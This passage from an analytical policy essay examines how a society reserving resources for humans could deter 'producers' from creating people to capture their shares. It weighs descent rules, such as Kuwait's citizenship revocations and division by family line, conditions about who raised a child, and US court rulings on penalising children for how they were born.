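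A narrow descent rule can also tempt ordinary families to commit fraud. GDN Online reports that a Kuwaiti woman who was pregnant by her Saudi former husband had her father register the baby as his own. This made her son a Kuwaiti citizen and legally her brother.

Kuwait began a campaign to revoke citizenship in March 2024 and authorised DNA evidence that December. By 15 April 2026 an independent monitor had counted more than 71,000 revocations, about 4.6% of all citizens, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*. An anonymous Kuwaiti academic estimated the total at 250,000 to 300,000, including the wives, children and grandchildren whose status depended on those people. The interior minister had put the number at close to 50,000 in August 2025. Revocations continued in December 2026, when the official gazette listed 33 more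 (Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026)).

New Lines Magazine found that most of the people who lost their citizenship had gained it legally and without using false parents, many by marrying Kuwaiti men. More than 31,000 women who had gained citizenship through marriage lost it in about two months. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Kuwait 2025* criticises the government for applying new rules retroactively, which affected women most. Under an April 2026 decree, people who lose citizenship also lose every benefit that came with it and can't challenge the decision in court (KPMG (2026)).

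Biological children can also lose citizenship for what a parent did. In November 2026 the government took citizenship from a naturalised man, his 15 biological children and three people he had falsely registered (Arab Times' *Brother Listed as Son, Syrians Added as Children* (2026)). In at least one family that had held citizenship from the start, a father who had registered fictitious children lost his citizenship but his biological children kept theirs, according to Arab Times.

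Descent rules also let a government punish a whole family at once. In May 2026 Kuwait revoked the citizenship of exiled dissident Fawaz Al-Kathiri's father, and Al-Kathiri's brothers lost theirs because theirs derived from his. Al-Kathiri denied any fraud and said the only reason was that he was his father's son (Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Citizenship as a political weapon* (2026)).

DNA testing works well against the fraud that Kuwait found, because the children had no genetic link to their supposed fathers. It would not keep out fifty children whom an eligible man fathered for a fee. A society that relied on it would also risk building a system like Kuwait's for stripping people of their rights.

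### Recent limits on citizenship by descent

Several countries have tightened their rules on descent for reasons unrelated to produced people. These changes are useful models because a reserved share might rely on similar laws.

Italy used to recognise citizenship through any number of generations if the family could trace an unbroken line to someone who was alive after the country's unification in 1861. The government restricted this in March 2025, and a person born abroad with another nationality now generally qualifies only if a parent or grandparent holds only Italian citizenship, or did at death, or if an Italian parent lived in Italy for two continuous years before the birth.

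Canadian citizens born abroad usually could not pass citizenship to children who were also born abroad until Canada changed its law in December 2025. They now can if they spent at least 1,095 days in Canada before the child's birth. This "substantial connection" test is looser than the old rule, but it makes citizenship by descent depend on the parent's time in Canada as well as on ancestry.

Either rule would stop a producer who used a parent with only a distant connection to the country, such as an Argentine with one Italian great-grandfather, but not one who hired a front parent living in Rome or Toronto. Both rules mainly cover children born abroad, so the producer could also arrange for the births to happen inside the country. For a global share, no birth would count as abroad, and a limit on generations would make little sense because it would eventually exclude everyone's descendants.

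The American dispute is over whether being born in the country is enough for citizenship. For more than a century, nearly everyone born in the United States has been a citizen. In January 2025 President Trump issued an order that sought to deny citizenship to a baby if the mother was in the country unlawfully or temporarily and the father was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. The dispute reached the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Barbara*. Neither side's rule would do much to stop a producer. If birth in the United States is enough, the producer can use an American clinic. The order defines "mother" and "father" as the immediate biological progenitors, so the producer could satisfy it by buying eggs or sperm from American citizens.

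### Dividing shares by family line

Giving each of the five branches a fifth of the stock, or 1,400 shares, would have avoided the Gore trust's problem. A fourth child in Susan's branch would then have taken shares only from Susan's other children, and nobody would have gained by adopting Jan.

A reserved share could work in the same way. Under *division by family line*, which lawyers call per stirpes, children's shares come out of their own parents' shares. If a front parent with a $1 million share has 100 children, the 101 people get about $9,900 each, and everybody outside the family keeps what they had.

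In the running example, dividing the pool by family line turns the producer's profit into a loss. The producer captures half of each child's share and pays $125,000 per child. Under the ordinary fixed pool, 100 children would bring in about $50 million and cost $12.5 million. Under division by family line, the 100 children together hold about $990,000, so the producer captures about $495,000 and loses about $12 million.

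Producing even one child is unlikely to be profitable. The child would receive $500,000, of which the producer would capture $250,000 and keep $125,000 after costs. But the front parent gives up $500,000 and would normally want at least that much in return. The exception is someone who needs cash and has a share they can't legally sell. They might accept $50,000 to have a child whose share the producer could then exploit. That would be a nasty trade, but a small one, and it wouldn't reduce anyone else's share.

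The rule would also discourage false registration. A Kuwaiti who sold a place in his family file lost nothing unless the authorities caught him. If each new name had reduced his own family's benefits, he would have charged much more, and his real children would have had a reason to report him.

A rule based on descent would even limit the damage from producers who aren't after money. They could still create people, but doing so wouldn't shrink strangers' shares.

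The law would have to trace descent through a legal parent who agreed to have the child. If it traced descent through genetic parents, every sperm donation could shrink the donor's share, and clinics would probably run out of donors. A producer could also steal someone's cells and reduce that person's wealth by making children from them.

### Sharing a vote

Shulman and Bostrom's idea of making duplicates share their creator's vote follows similar logic. If the front parent and the 100 children shared one vote, each would have about a hundredth of it. If 70 of the children supported the producer's candidate and 30 opposed, the producer would gain a net 0.4 of a vote instead of 40.

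A sharing rule is much harder to defend for children than for duplicates. When like-minded duplicates share a vote, together they have about as much influence as their maker had before. Children sharing a vote would each have less say than other citizens because of how many siblings they had, and no democracy reduces an adult's vote for that reason. Sharing money at least has a familiar precedent, since people in large families already tend to inherit less.

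### Large families, unequal lines and children without parents

Dividing the reserved resources by family line would hurt many people who have nothing to do with producers. A couple with $1 million each would have about $667,000 per person if they had one child, but $250,000 per person if they had six. If the reservation exists because humans can no longer earn a living, the children of the larger family can't easily make up the difference.

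The gap would grow over time. Suppose everyone starts with an equal share, each couple's shares eventually pass to their children, and people marry into families of the same size as their own. After three generations, people from one-child families would have eight times the original share and people from three-child families about 30% of it, a ratio of 27 to one.

A guaranteed minimum would help. In the running example, competing producers stop when a share falls to $250,000. So a society could promise every child somewhat less, say $200,000, and add money from the common pool whenever the family's own shares fell short. Producing people to collect the minimum would then lose money. But the safe minimum would fall as production became cheaper. If a person cost $12,500 to produce, the minimum would have to be below $25,000, which might be too little to live on. A minimum would also bring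 back some of the cost to strangers, because a producer who doesn't care about money could still create people and leave the common pool to support them.

Another compromise would give each parent an allowance of, say, two children whose shares come from the common pool. Shares for any later children would come out of the family's own. Most ordinary families would notice no difference. But a producer could recruit 50 front parents instead of one and have 100 children with shares from the common pool. People who didn't want children could also sell their allowances.

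Children without an eligible parent are the hardest to fit into the scheme. An orphan can inherit the parents' shares, but a foundling or a baby whom a company made without a front parent has nobody to inherit from. Paying these children full shares from a common fund would give producers a reason to leave children without legal parents. Kuwait has had a small version of this problem. Its law makes special provision for people of unknown parentage, and Okaz reports that a Sudanese man used forged papers to pass himself off as one of the children the state had brought up. A court sentenced him in his absence to life imprisonment. Paying parentless children only the minimum would remove most of the incentive, but they would then start life with less than almost anyone else and no family to support them.

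## Would a condition about upbringing work?

An *upbringing condition* makes eligibility depend on who raised a person, and how. Under the simplest version, a child qualifies only if eligible humans raised the child. A producer can buy eggs, hire a surrogate and pay a stranger to sign a birth certificate, but paying people to raise large numbers of children for eighteen years is much harder.

In the running example, the condition removes nearly all the profit from producing people if the law also limits how many children one adult can raise. But officials would have trouble checking whether someone met the condition, and it would deny a share to the children who had the worst childhoods.

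### An inheritance rule about upbringing

The Uniform Probate Code, a model law that American states can adopt, already contains a test of this sort for inheritance in *Section 2-705. Class Gifts Construed to Accord with Intestate Succession; Exceptions* (2015). The section covers gifts to a group, such as "my grandchildren", when the will or trust doesn't define the group. The 2015 text predates a 2019 revision. *The Uniform Probate Code's New Intestacy and Class Gift Provisions* (Fellows and Gallanis, 2021) explains that the revision bases inheritance largely on the Uniform Parentage Act's rules about who is a parent.

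Under the older text, upbringing matters in two situations:

- **A child of unmarried parents.** A man leaves a trust to his son's descendants, and the son has a child with a woman he never marries. The child counts only if the son, a relative of the son, or a spouse of one of them "functioned as a parent" before the child turned 18. If the mother and her new husband raised the child alone, the child gets nothing from the trust.
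- **An adopted person.** A woman leaves a trust to her daughter's descendants, and the daughter adopts somebody. That person counts if the adoption took place before the age of 18, if the daughter was already the person's stepparent or foster parent, or if she functioned as a parent before the person turned 18.

The Uniform Probate Code's *Subpart 2. Parent-Child Relationship* (2015) defines "functioning as a parent" to mean behaving as a parent would and doing what parents customarily do. That includes meeting a parent's responsibilities, openly treating the child as one's own, taking a real part in the child's upbringing and living in the same household.

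The adoption rule stops people from using adult adoption to give someone part of another person's gift. In the code's example, a couple adopts a 47-year-old man, and he takes nothing from the trust that the wife's parent set up. The official comment's justification is that a typical giver would want this result. The rule would probably have settled the Gore case without an inquiry into motive, since Susan Gore had never been anything like a parent to the former husband she adopted.

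States can choose a simpler test. Massachusetts considers only whether the person was a minor when adopted. *The Succession Rights of Adopted Adults* proposes excluding people adopted as adults unless they lived with the adopter's family as a regular member while they were minors. The date of an adoption is much easier to prove than how someone was raised, but a producer could meet the Massachusetts test by having a front parent adopt a thousand babies at birth.

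Copying the code word for word would not stop a producer either. Its upbringing tests apply to adopted people and to children of unmarried parents, while children born through surrogacy or other assisted reproduction count under separate parentage rules. Lawmakers would have to extend the test to everyone. Failing it would also have more serious consequences than it does under the code. A child whom the code leaves out of a grandfather's trust can still inherit from the people who raised them, but a child who failed the test for a reserved share might have no other income.

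### What human carers would cost

Under the condition, producing a person requires human time. Suppose a producer pays one carer $60,000 a year to raise three children. Over 18 years that comes to $1.08 million, or $360,000 per child, which raises the cost of producing a person from $125,000 to $485,000. The producer still captures $500,000 from the first person, so the profit on that person falls from $375,000 to $15,000.

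A lone producer would then stop at about 120 million people instead of 8 billion, by the same formula as before. Its total profit would fall from $1,000 trillion to just under $1 trillion, and existing people would lose about 1.5% of their shares instead of half. Those 120 million children would need about 40 million carers. Competing producers would otherwise create 24 billion people, and raising them would take 8 billion carers, which is everybody alive at the start.

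The result depends heavily on how many children each carer looks after:

| Children per carer | Cost of each produced person | People made by a lone producer | People made under unlimited competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,205,000 | None | None |
| 3 | $485,000 | 0.12 billion | 0.25 billion |
| 5 | $341,000 | 1.7 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 10 | $233,000 | 3.7 billion | 9.2 billion |
| 20 | $179,000 | 5.4 billion | 14.3 billion |

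A rule that only required a human carer would push producers towards the bottom row. The law would need to limit the number of children per carer, and a widow with four children would break a limit of three unless the law made exceptions for families like hers.

The timing of payments matters too. At 5% interest, wages of $360,000 spread over 18 years are worth about $234,000 today. A lone producer that received its half of each share at birth would make about 1.4 billion people, even with three children per carer. Holding the share until the child turns 18 would prevent this, because the $500,000 the producer captures would be worth only about $208,000 today, less than the carer's wages alone. A society might want to wait anyway, because nobody can know before then who raised the child.

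Carers who hold reserved shares would probably ask for more than $60,000, since a $1 million share earns them $50,000 a year at 5% interest. Without discounting, the example stops being profitable at a salary of $62,500.

Bigger shares would also raise carers' pay. With shares worth $28 million, the producer captures $14 million from the first person, but if carers demanded $2.4 million a year, raising a child would cost $14.4 million and the producer would lose money. However, some people like looking after children and would do it for much less than the average person would. A lone producer who wanted only a few thousand children could probably find enough carers like this.

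The condition does little to stop producers who already have carers. Members of a religious movement might raise its children without pay, and a state could place the children it produces in its own nurseries and boarding schools.

### Hired carers and nominal households

The law would have to decide whether a paid carer counts. A nanny may feed a child and sit up through a fever without claiming to be a parent. If nannies count, Xu Bo's children in Irvine satisfied the condition although he had never met them, but excluding nannies might mean that a child whose parents travel for work fails it.

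Eligibility for reserved shares shouldn't depend on whether a child's carer was unpaid, because that would disqualify children in foster care, whose carers usually receive an allowance. The 2017 Uniform Parentage Act has such a rule for deciding who is a legal parent. A court can recognise someone who has long acted as a child's parent, but only if that person took on the role without expecting to be paid. A better test for reserved shares would be whether the same adult cared for the child for years and had the authority to make decisions for the child. This would also make it harder for the producer to get the money, because a carer with real authority might come to love the child and refuse to hand it over.

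A producer could avoid most of the cost by faking the household. It might register three children at the address of someone who poses as their parent and visits once a week, and leave their daily care to machines. Kuwait exposed false fathers with DNA tests, but no laboratory test can show who raised a child. Officials would have to rely on school and medical records, neighbours and the children. A producer could coach the children and fabricate family photographs.

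In an ordinary inheritance dispute, relatives have a strong reason to investigate a claim. Each of the Gore cousins, for example, stood to lose about $4.6 million. A false claim on a global pool costs every other person roughly a hundredth of a cent, so nobody would hire a lawyer to contest it. The state would have to check claims itself, and frequent home visits would put every family under inspection for 18 years to catch a few producers.

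### Families that already use AI

Many ordinary children already spend time with machines that talk. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. The Pew Research Center found later that year that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots and roughly three in ten did so daily. Further results, published in February 2026, showed that 54% used them for help with schoolwork and 12% for emotional support or advice. Younger children seem to use chatbots much less. In another Pew survey in 2025, 8% of parents with a child of 12 or under said the child used one.

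The researchers asked whether children used AI and what for, not how much of their care it supplied. Nobody appears to have measured how much of an ordinary child's care machines now provide. A teenager who asks a chatbot about algebra, or even about a break-up, may also have two attentive parents. But the figures are high enough to rule out a condition that disqualifies a child for receiving any care from a machine.

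A limit on hours would be hard to set. Many loved children spend most of their waking day at nursery or school, and if an AI tutor taught part of the school day, a child might spend more weekday hours with software than with either parent. But a generous limit would be cheap for a producer to meet. If the law required only two hours of human care a day, one carer could look after four groups of three children in an eight-hour shift, at a cost of $90,000 per child over 18 years. A lone producer would then make about 4.2 billion people.

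Testing for the presence of a human would make more sense than testing for the absence of machines. The condition could be that at least one adult lives with the child, has done so for years, makes the important decisions and comes when something goes wrong at night. A family with an AI tutor, a talking toy and a robot that does the laundry would easily meet this condition, while a parent in name only would fail it if officials found out. The condition is close to what the probate code already means by functioning as a parent, and it leaves parents free to use whatever help they like.

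Even this test has hard cases. A severely disabled father might depend on a robot to lift, wash and feed his daughter while he talks to her, comforts her and decides about her schooling. The test should count him as raising her. But a front parent with fifty children could describe their arrangement in almost the same words, so officials would have to inspect each home closely to tell the two apart.

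### Could machines raise a child?

The condition matters mainly if machines can raise children, because otherwise a producer will need human carers whatever the law requires. Some of the fullest discussion of machines raising children comes from people planning voyages to other stars.

*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) describes a "Founder" probe that would carry frozen embryos or genetic data to another star, build a habitat from local materials, and grow the first colonists there. No adult humans would be aboard, so the AI would have to raise the children. Earlier writers had suggested android parents running an expert system with good language skills. Hein and Baxter call this perhaps optimistic, because nobody yet knows exactly what other people contribute to a child's development. They also raise practical problems, including that children may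 get some of their gut bacteria from the people around them and would need some way to acquire a culture.

The evidence cited is necessarily thin. In the 1970s a group of deaf children in Nicaragua spontaneously developed their own sign language, which suggests that children can create some culture among themselves, though these children had adults around them. The paleoanthropologist Ian Tattersall predicted that infants stranded without any adults would develop pathologically and die out. But his scenario has no android parents either, so it doesn't show that a capable machine would fail at raising children.

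Hein and Baxter also ask whether the machine should imprint particular values, such as a religion, on the children. A producer's machine could teach thousands of children at once to be generous to the producer.

In an earlier debate about robots on Earth, Sharkey and Sharkey's *The crying shame of robot nannies* warned about robots that might replace a child's main carers part-time or full-time. They were concerned about privacy, robots physically restraining children, and children believing that a machine cared for them. In a reply to commentators, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) explained that their main worry was psychological harm to children cared for only, or almost only, by robots. They had deliberately chosen the extreme case, as engineers test a system until it breaks and then work backwards to find where the trouble began.

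Bryson (2010), in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, thought the Sharkeys' case was too extreme to be useful. She expected parents to see that a robot was much like a television and couldn't be relied on to provide enough care by itself. Somebody responsible would also still have to be near enough to deal with an emergency, so she concluded that robots would mostly add to human care. This still seems a reasonable prediction about ordinary parents, and nothing in the recent surveys contradicts it. But it assumes that parents want their children to do well. A producer who wants only the child's share of resources might accept care that no loving parent would, so the extreme case is the relevant one here.

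A chatbot can now hold a long conversation with a child, remember earlier ones and teach the child to read, which no robot nanny could do in 2010. Nobody has tested whether an infant can form a healthy attachment to a machine with no human carer present, and an ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve the experiment.

### The Bucharest study

The best evidence on what happens when children lack devoted carers comes from Romania. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, is the only randomised trial comparing foster care with institutional care. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* combines nearly 20 years of its results.

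The researchers screened 187 young children in six Bucharest institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. The remaining 136 were between about 6 and 31 months old. The researchers drew slips of paper from a hat to decide which half would go to foster families and which would stay in institutional care. Foster care was so rare in the city that the team had to build its own network of 56 families, with social workers who encouraged the foster parents to commit to the child. The researchers assessed the children six times between the ages of 30 months and 18 years.

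The foster children did better on average, and the advantage lasted:

- Their IQ scores were 0.39 standard deviations higher. That is about six points if scores varied as much in this group as in the general population.
- They were physically larger, by 0.28 standard deviations.
- They had far fewer signs of reactive attachment disorder, in which a child rarely seeks or accepts comfort from adults. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations.
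- They were less likely to be indiscriminately friendly with strangers, and had somewhat fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression.

Foster care made no clear difference to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or to the measure of brain activity used in the analysis. The trial probably understates the benefit of families, because all but 13 of the children in the comparison group had moved from institutions to family care by age 18. The trial therefore mostly compares getting a family early with getting one later. The researchers left decisions about later placements to the Romanian authorities and kept no child in an institution just for the study.

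Foster care didn't improve every outcome. A 2026 follow-up, *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, found that at an average age of 22.6, the foster group had a higher body mass index and larger waists than those who had remained in institutional care.

This research is most relevant to a producer who raises children cheaply in a human-staffed institution. In Bucharest such institutions provided food, shelter and a few overworked adults, and the children suffered. A producer with one carer for every twenty children could satisfy a loosely written upbringing condition and do the same damage. That harm is a reason to limit the number of children per carer, even if the limit didn't affect profits.

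The trial leaves the question about machines open because its results fit two possibilities. If infants mainly need prompt and consistent responses, a good machine might supply much of what the Bucharest institutions lacked. It could care for a single child and respond to every cry within a second, at any hour, which no institution manages. If infants need a human being, a machine would not be enough, however quickly it responded. Companionship from other children is also unlikely to be enough. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* (Nelson, Zeanah and Fox, 2019) describes experiments in which monkeys that grew up with peers but no mother became anxious, impulsive adults with abnormal responses to stress.

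### Children who fail the condition

The main objection to an upbringing condition is that it takes the share from the people who received the least care. A girl raised by machines because a company wanted her income would lose $1 million at 18, though she had done nothing wrong. Whether a society may ever penalise children for what their makers did is a wider question, but this rule is especially harsh because it penalises the children most likely to need help.

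A condition about upbringing could exclude people who have nothing to do with producers. Nelson and colleagues cite an estimate of 8 million children living in institutions worldwide. If the condition required a parent in a household, most of them would fail it. An exception for neglected children would fix that, but it would also readmit the children the condition was meant to exclude, and a producer could make children qualify by neglecting them.

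The exclusion might even become hereditary. If only eligible humans could raise eligible children, a woman who failed the condition couldn't make her own son eligible, however well she raised him, unless an eligible adult raised him with her. Letting any human do the raising would avoid this, but people without shares would need work, so after a generation a producer could cheaply hire the first group it had produced to raise a second group, who would then be eligible.

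One reply is that officials could visit every baby in the first months of life and settle the child's status by the age of two, so that nobody grew up unsure of it. The timing fits research on child development. Nelson and colleagues report that in the Bucharest trial, children who reached a foster family by 15 months developed better language, and those placed by 24 months formed more secure attachments. In a separate study of Romanian children adopted in Britain, those who had spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected, according to *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* (2025).

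But if the decision were made at age two, the producer could dismiss the carers then. Human care for 24 months costs only $40,000 per child at the same wage and ratio, so a lone producer would again make about 5.9 billion people. Care after age two also matters to the children. By late adolescence, 37 of the 65 foster children the Bucharest team followed were no longer with their original foster family, and these 37 were doing worse on average than those who had stayed. The moves may not have caused all of the difference, since more troubled children may also be harder to keep.

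The other reply is to use the condition to find children rather than exclude them. When officials discovered a child without a human carer, they would move the child to a family, and the child would qualify by growing up there. Similarly, the probate code allows a person to gain a functioning parent at any time before 18. Late help can do some good. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (2026) links psychological therapy and special educational support in childhood to later improvement among the Romanian adoptees, though the study can't prove the help caused it.

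Moving the child also hurts a producer that wants money, because the producer loses control of the child and therefore most of what it captures from the child's share. But the move would not restore other people's shares, because the child now holds one too.

Officials would have to find enough families to take the children. In Bucharest, a research team and Romanian officials needed an advertising campaign to find 56 households for 68 children. A producer with artificial wombs could deliver that many babies in an afternoon. Older children might also resist the move. If a seven-year-old had become attached to the machine that raised her, losing it might feel like losing a parent, and officials could not learn from studies of human foster care whether to let her keep it.

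## May a person be refused a share because of who made them?

The main argument for giving produced people full shares is that no child has a say in who arranges its birth. The main argument against it is that the more reliably society grants full shares to produced people, the more people producers will create. A smaller guaranteed share would ease this conflict, but it would give some people a lower legal rank from birth, and the gap would probably widen as society grew richer.

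### The case for a full share

Bostrom and Shulman propose a Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination. Under this principle, two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they differ in ontogeny, the way they came into existence. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. The principle is mainly meant to protect digital minds, but it is less controversial for produced people, because nobody doubts that a human child can be conscious. A baby whom a company ordered feels hunger and pain as other babies do. If society reserves a share because humans need it, that baby has the same claim as any other.

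American judges have reasoned in a similar way about children born outside marriage. Louise Levy, a domestic servant in Louisiana, supported five such children. After she died, they sued the doctor who had treated her. State law allowed a surviving "child" to sue, but Louisiana's courts read the word as excluding children born outside marriage, partly to discourage such births. In *Levy v. Louisiana* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the children because nothing they had done was relevant to the harm their mother suffered. The justices added that such children have to pay taxes and serve in the army if drafted, and asked how the law could deny them the rights that go with those duties. Produced people would have the same duties, so the same argument would apply to them.

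The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weber v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co* (1972) involved something closer to a fixed pool. Henry Stokes died in 1967 after an accident at work. He had been living with his partner Willie Mae Weber, their child and four children from his marriage. Weber gave birth to their second child after his death. Louisiana capped compensation at 65% of his wages, however many children he had, and let Weber's two children claim only what the other four left over. Those four had already received more than the maximum from a related settlement, so Weber's two got nothing.

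If all six children had shared a capped sum equally, each of the four would have received a sixth of it instead of a quarter. Eight of the nine justices ruled for Weber's children anyway. Louisiana's highest court had argued that the law only put them in a less favourable position and did not shut them out, but the justices thought this made no difference. They wrote that "no child is responsible for his birth", and that penalising the child is an unjust and ineffectual way to deter the parent. Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated this reasoning in a Social Security case.

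The U.S. Supreme Court's *Plyler v. Doe* (1982) applied the same idea to children who were in the country unlawfully. A 1975 Texas law withheld school funding for them, and the school district in Tyler later began charging them tuition. The Court struck the law down by five votes to four. The majority accepted that a state might deny benefits to adults who had chosen to enter unlawfully, but reasoned that the children could control neither their parents' conduct nor their own status. It also worried about a permanent caste of people who were wanted by some employers as cheap labour but denied ordinary benefits by law.

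In June 2026 the Supreme Court also rejected President Trump's birthright citizenship order by six votes to three, so children born in the United States to undocumented or temporary immigrants are still citizens at birth. Samson (2026), in *Supreme Court strikes down Trump’s birthright citizenship order*, reports that five of the six justices relied on the Fourteenth Amendment and Brett Kavanaugh relied on a federal statute. The majority held that the Constitution gives citizenship to "every free-born person in this land", according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court ends Trump’s birthright citizenship change* (2026). Judges would still have to decide whether leaving an artificial womb counts as being born.

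### What these rulings leave open

The justices could call penalising children ineffectual because they didn't believe that people were having children, or crossing the border, to get the benefit in question. In *Glona*, a companion case to *Levy* about a mother's claim over her son's death, the U.S. Supreme Court called it "farfetched" to assume that women have children outside marriage to collect damages when the children die. In *Plyler*, the majority found that migrants came to Texas for jobs and that few, if any, came for free schooling.

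A producer, by contrast, creates children for the money, so refusing the money would probably deter production. The rulings are therefore less useful for predicting whether refusal would work than for judging whether it would be just. Even if refusal deterred producers, it would still penalize children who did nothing wrong.

The rulings also depend on what the state is withholding. The *Plyler* majority treated schooling as a special case, because a child who never learns to read is at a disadvantage for life. Chief Justice Warren Burger, in dissent, took the majority to imply that a state need not pay welfare to people who are in the country unlawfully. Lewis Powell, who had joined the majority, thought denying welfare to their children would be just as wrong as denying them schooling. The rulings may therefore protect a reserved share more strongly if it is all that a person has to live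 on than if it pays for luxuries.

Inheritance is another area where the justices have given states more freedom. In 1971 they let Louisiana prevent a daughter born outside marriage from sharing equally in her father's estate. *Weber* treated that case differently, partly because the father could have provided for her in a will. The justices later struck down an Illinois inheritance law that discriminated against children born outside marriage, so a legislature that described reserved shares as an inheritance could still face a challenge.

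Burger's dissent in *Plyler* is also a reason not to treat the matter as settled. He thought it senseless to deny children schooling, but he did not think the Constitution forbade it. He argued that the law often treats people differently because of things they can't control, such as illness or the district where they live, and that deportation also penalizes children. He thought a state with limited money may reasonably put lawful residents first. The Heritage Foundation's *Every State Should Challenge Plyler v. Doe* urges states to bring cases that might overturn the ruling, arguing that benefits for children encourage their parents to stay unlawfully and take resources from citizens. In any case, the Fourteenth Amendment binds only American governments, so a global reserved share would need its own constitution.

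### The case for exclusion

Bostrom and Shulman do not think equal moral status always requires equal treatment. Parents may favour their own children, and a promise can give one person a claim that another lacks. Practical reasons can also outweigh the case for equal treatment. If somebody illegally mass-produces copies of a mind, the law might limit the copies' political power while similar minds with a different origin keep theirs. This would reduce the incentive to make such copies and the damage they could do.

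This exception is the closest published argument for excluding produced people, but it applies poorly to them. It covers illegally made copies and restricts their political power, with no mention of income. The copies might also share some of the blame. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related AI instances could share responsibilities, just as a person is responsible for what they did last year. A copy that remembers deciding to copy itself illegally has little ground for complaint, but a child had no part in the decision to produce them.

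The exception is also tentative. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* is a working outline from a book its authors abandoned, as one of them explained in a reply to the online critique *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*.

Existing holders also have a complaint, but it is against the producer, not the people produced. In the running example, a lone producer cuts every share from $1 million to $500,000. People who had planned their lives around the larger sum would lose a lot. They might also feel cheated if humans had accepted a small reservation in exchange for letting digital minds have nearly everything else. But a baby boom among ordinary families would dilute shares too, and few people would blame the babies for that.

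Holders might instead say that a community may look after its own members first, as states do when they spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom consider this defence of human privilege, but point out that digital minds working as advisers, administrators or assistants could become part of the community, which would then have to look after them too. A produced child who went to the local school and spoke the local language would be even harder to call an outsider.

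Excluding produced people is easier to defend if the reservation was only a settlement for the people alive when it began. Produced people would then have no claim of their own, but neither would other children born later. If society gives ordinary children a share because they are human, it needs a further reason to exclude produced children.

### The commitment problem

The best further reason is deterrence, but it faces what economists call a commitment problem. The policy that is best to announce in advance is not the one a government will want to carry out later. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain. A government that doesn't want people to build there announces that it won't build flood defences. But people expect the government to protect them once enough houses stand on the plain, so they build.

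A society that wanted no produced people could announce that they would get no share. If every producer believed this and wanted only money, nobody would create them and the rule would never hurt a child. But once a million produced children existed, refusing them shares would not undo their births. Voters would see the children on the news, lawyers would cite *Weber*, and the humane choice would be to pay. Producers could foresee this and doubt that the society would enforce its rule.

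Suppose producers think there is a probability p that society will eventually honour the shares. If they don't mind risk, creating the first person pays when:

p × k × (value of a share) > cost

In the running example, the scheme pays if p × $500,000 exceeds $125,000, so p must be above 25%. To deter producers, society would have to convince them that the chance of its relenting was below 25%, or below 1% if shares were worth $28 million and the cost were the same.

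A threat to refuse shares could turn out very badly if producers only half believe it. If they put the chance of refusal at 50%, unlimited competition would add 8 billion people instead of 24 billion. Society would then have to pay them all or leave them with nothing.

Refusing the first million children a share might prevent the next billion from being produced, because producers would see that the society would enforce its rule. But the society would be making an example of children to influence their producers. Refusal also wouldn't deter producers who wanted soldiers or believers and didn't care about the money.

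A threat to refuse produced people a share is harder to believe in a democracy, because no legislature can bind its successors for the eighteen years a child takes to grow up. Produced people would also become voters. They would make up half the population after a lone producer had finished, and three-quarters after unlimited competition, enough to repeal the rule. To make exclusion permanent, society would probably have to deny them the vote as well as the money. Penalizing producers instead, if that could be made to work, would avoid punishing the children.

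### A smaller guaranteed share

As a compromise between full inclusion and exclusion, a society could guarantee people produced for gain everything they need, including a home, medical care, schooling, legal protection, the vote and a basic income. It would divide the surplus equally among everyone else. Officials would have to identify who was produced for gain, which would be difficult when producers hide their motives.

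Like the guaranteed minimum under division by family line, this amount would have to stay below $250,000 in the running example to make production unprofitable. Suppose society sets it at $200,000.

If a producer who didn't want money created 8 billion people anyway, the new people's guarantees would cost $1.6 quadrillion. The original 8 billion people would divide the remaining $6.4 quadrillion and have $800,000 each, losing a fifth of their shares instead of half.

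The guarantee could not rise with general wealth, however, because the safe maximum depends on what a person costs to produce and how much the producer captures. If ordinary shares grew to $28 million and production costs didn't change, a produced person would still have to receive less than $250,000. With a guarantee of $200,000, an ordinary person would have 140 times as much as a produced person.

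A defender could argue that refusing produced people a share would not make them a lower caste, because nobody would be in need and children of rich parents already inherit far more than others. Harry Blackmun's separate opinion in *Plyler* gives this some support. He thought that denying children an education was like denying adults the vote, because either would create a permanent class of inferiors, and that benefits such as housing and public assistance were different. Produced people would have both schooling and the vote.

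But the children of rich parents inherit more because of what their parents own, whereas this law would itself rank people by origin. Louisiana had also let Weber's children claim a leftover amount, and the justices still found discrimination. It would matter a great deal whether the lower status was hereditary, because if the children of produced people also received only the guarantee, the law would create a caste in the literal sense.

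*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises talk of castes and exploitation on different grounds. It argues that humans resent servitude because they evolved to, and that an AI trained to want different things might not. If so, the worry about a lower caste may be misplaced for some digital minds. It would still apply to produced people, who would share other humans' evolved dislike of being treated as inferiors.

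Making the lower status temporary would be less objectionable. Suppose ordinary people received their shares at 18 and produced people received the same amount at 30. The extra twelve years would be a real disadvantage but would hardly make produced people a caste. At 5% interest, the $500,000 that the producer hoped to capture would be worth about $116,000 at the person's birth, less than the cost of production.

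If each share were worth $28 million, though, the wait would have to last about 97 years. A wait also wouldn't deter producers much if shares grew as fast as other investments. A temporary disadvantage would therefore work best when shares were modest, which is also when producers have the least to gain.

### Is the produced person wronged?

A producer who steals from a produced person wrongs that person as any thief would. It is harder to say whether creating someone for gain itself wrongs them, because they would not exist without the producer's plan.

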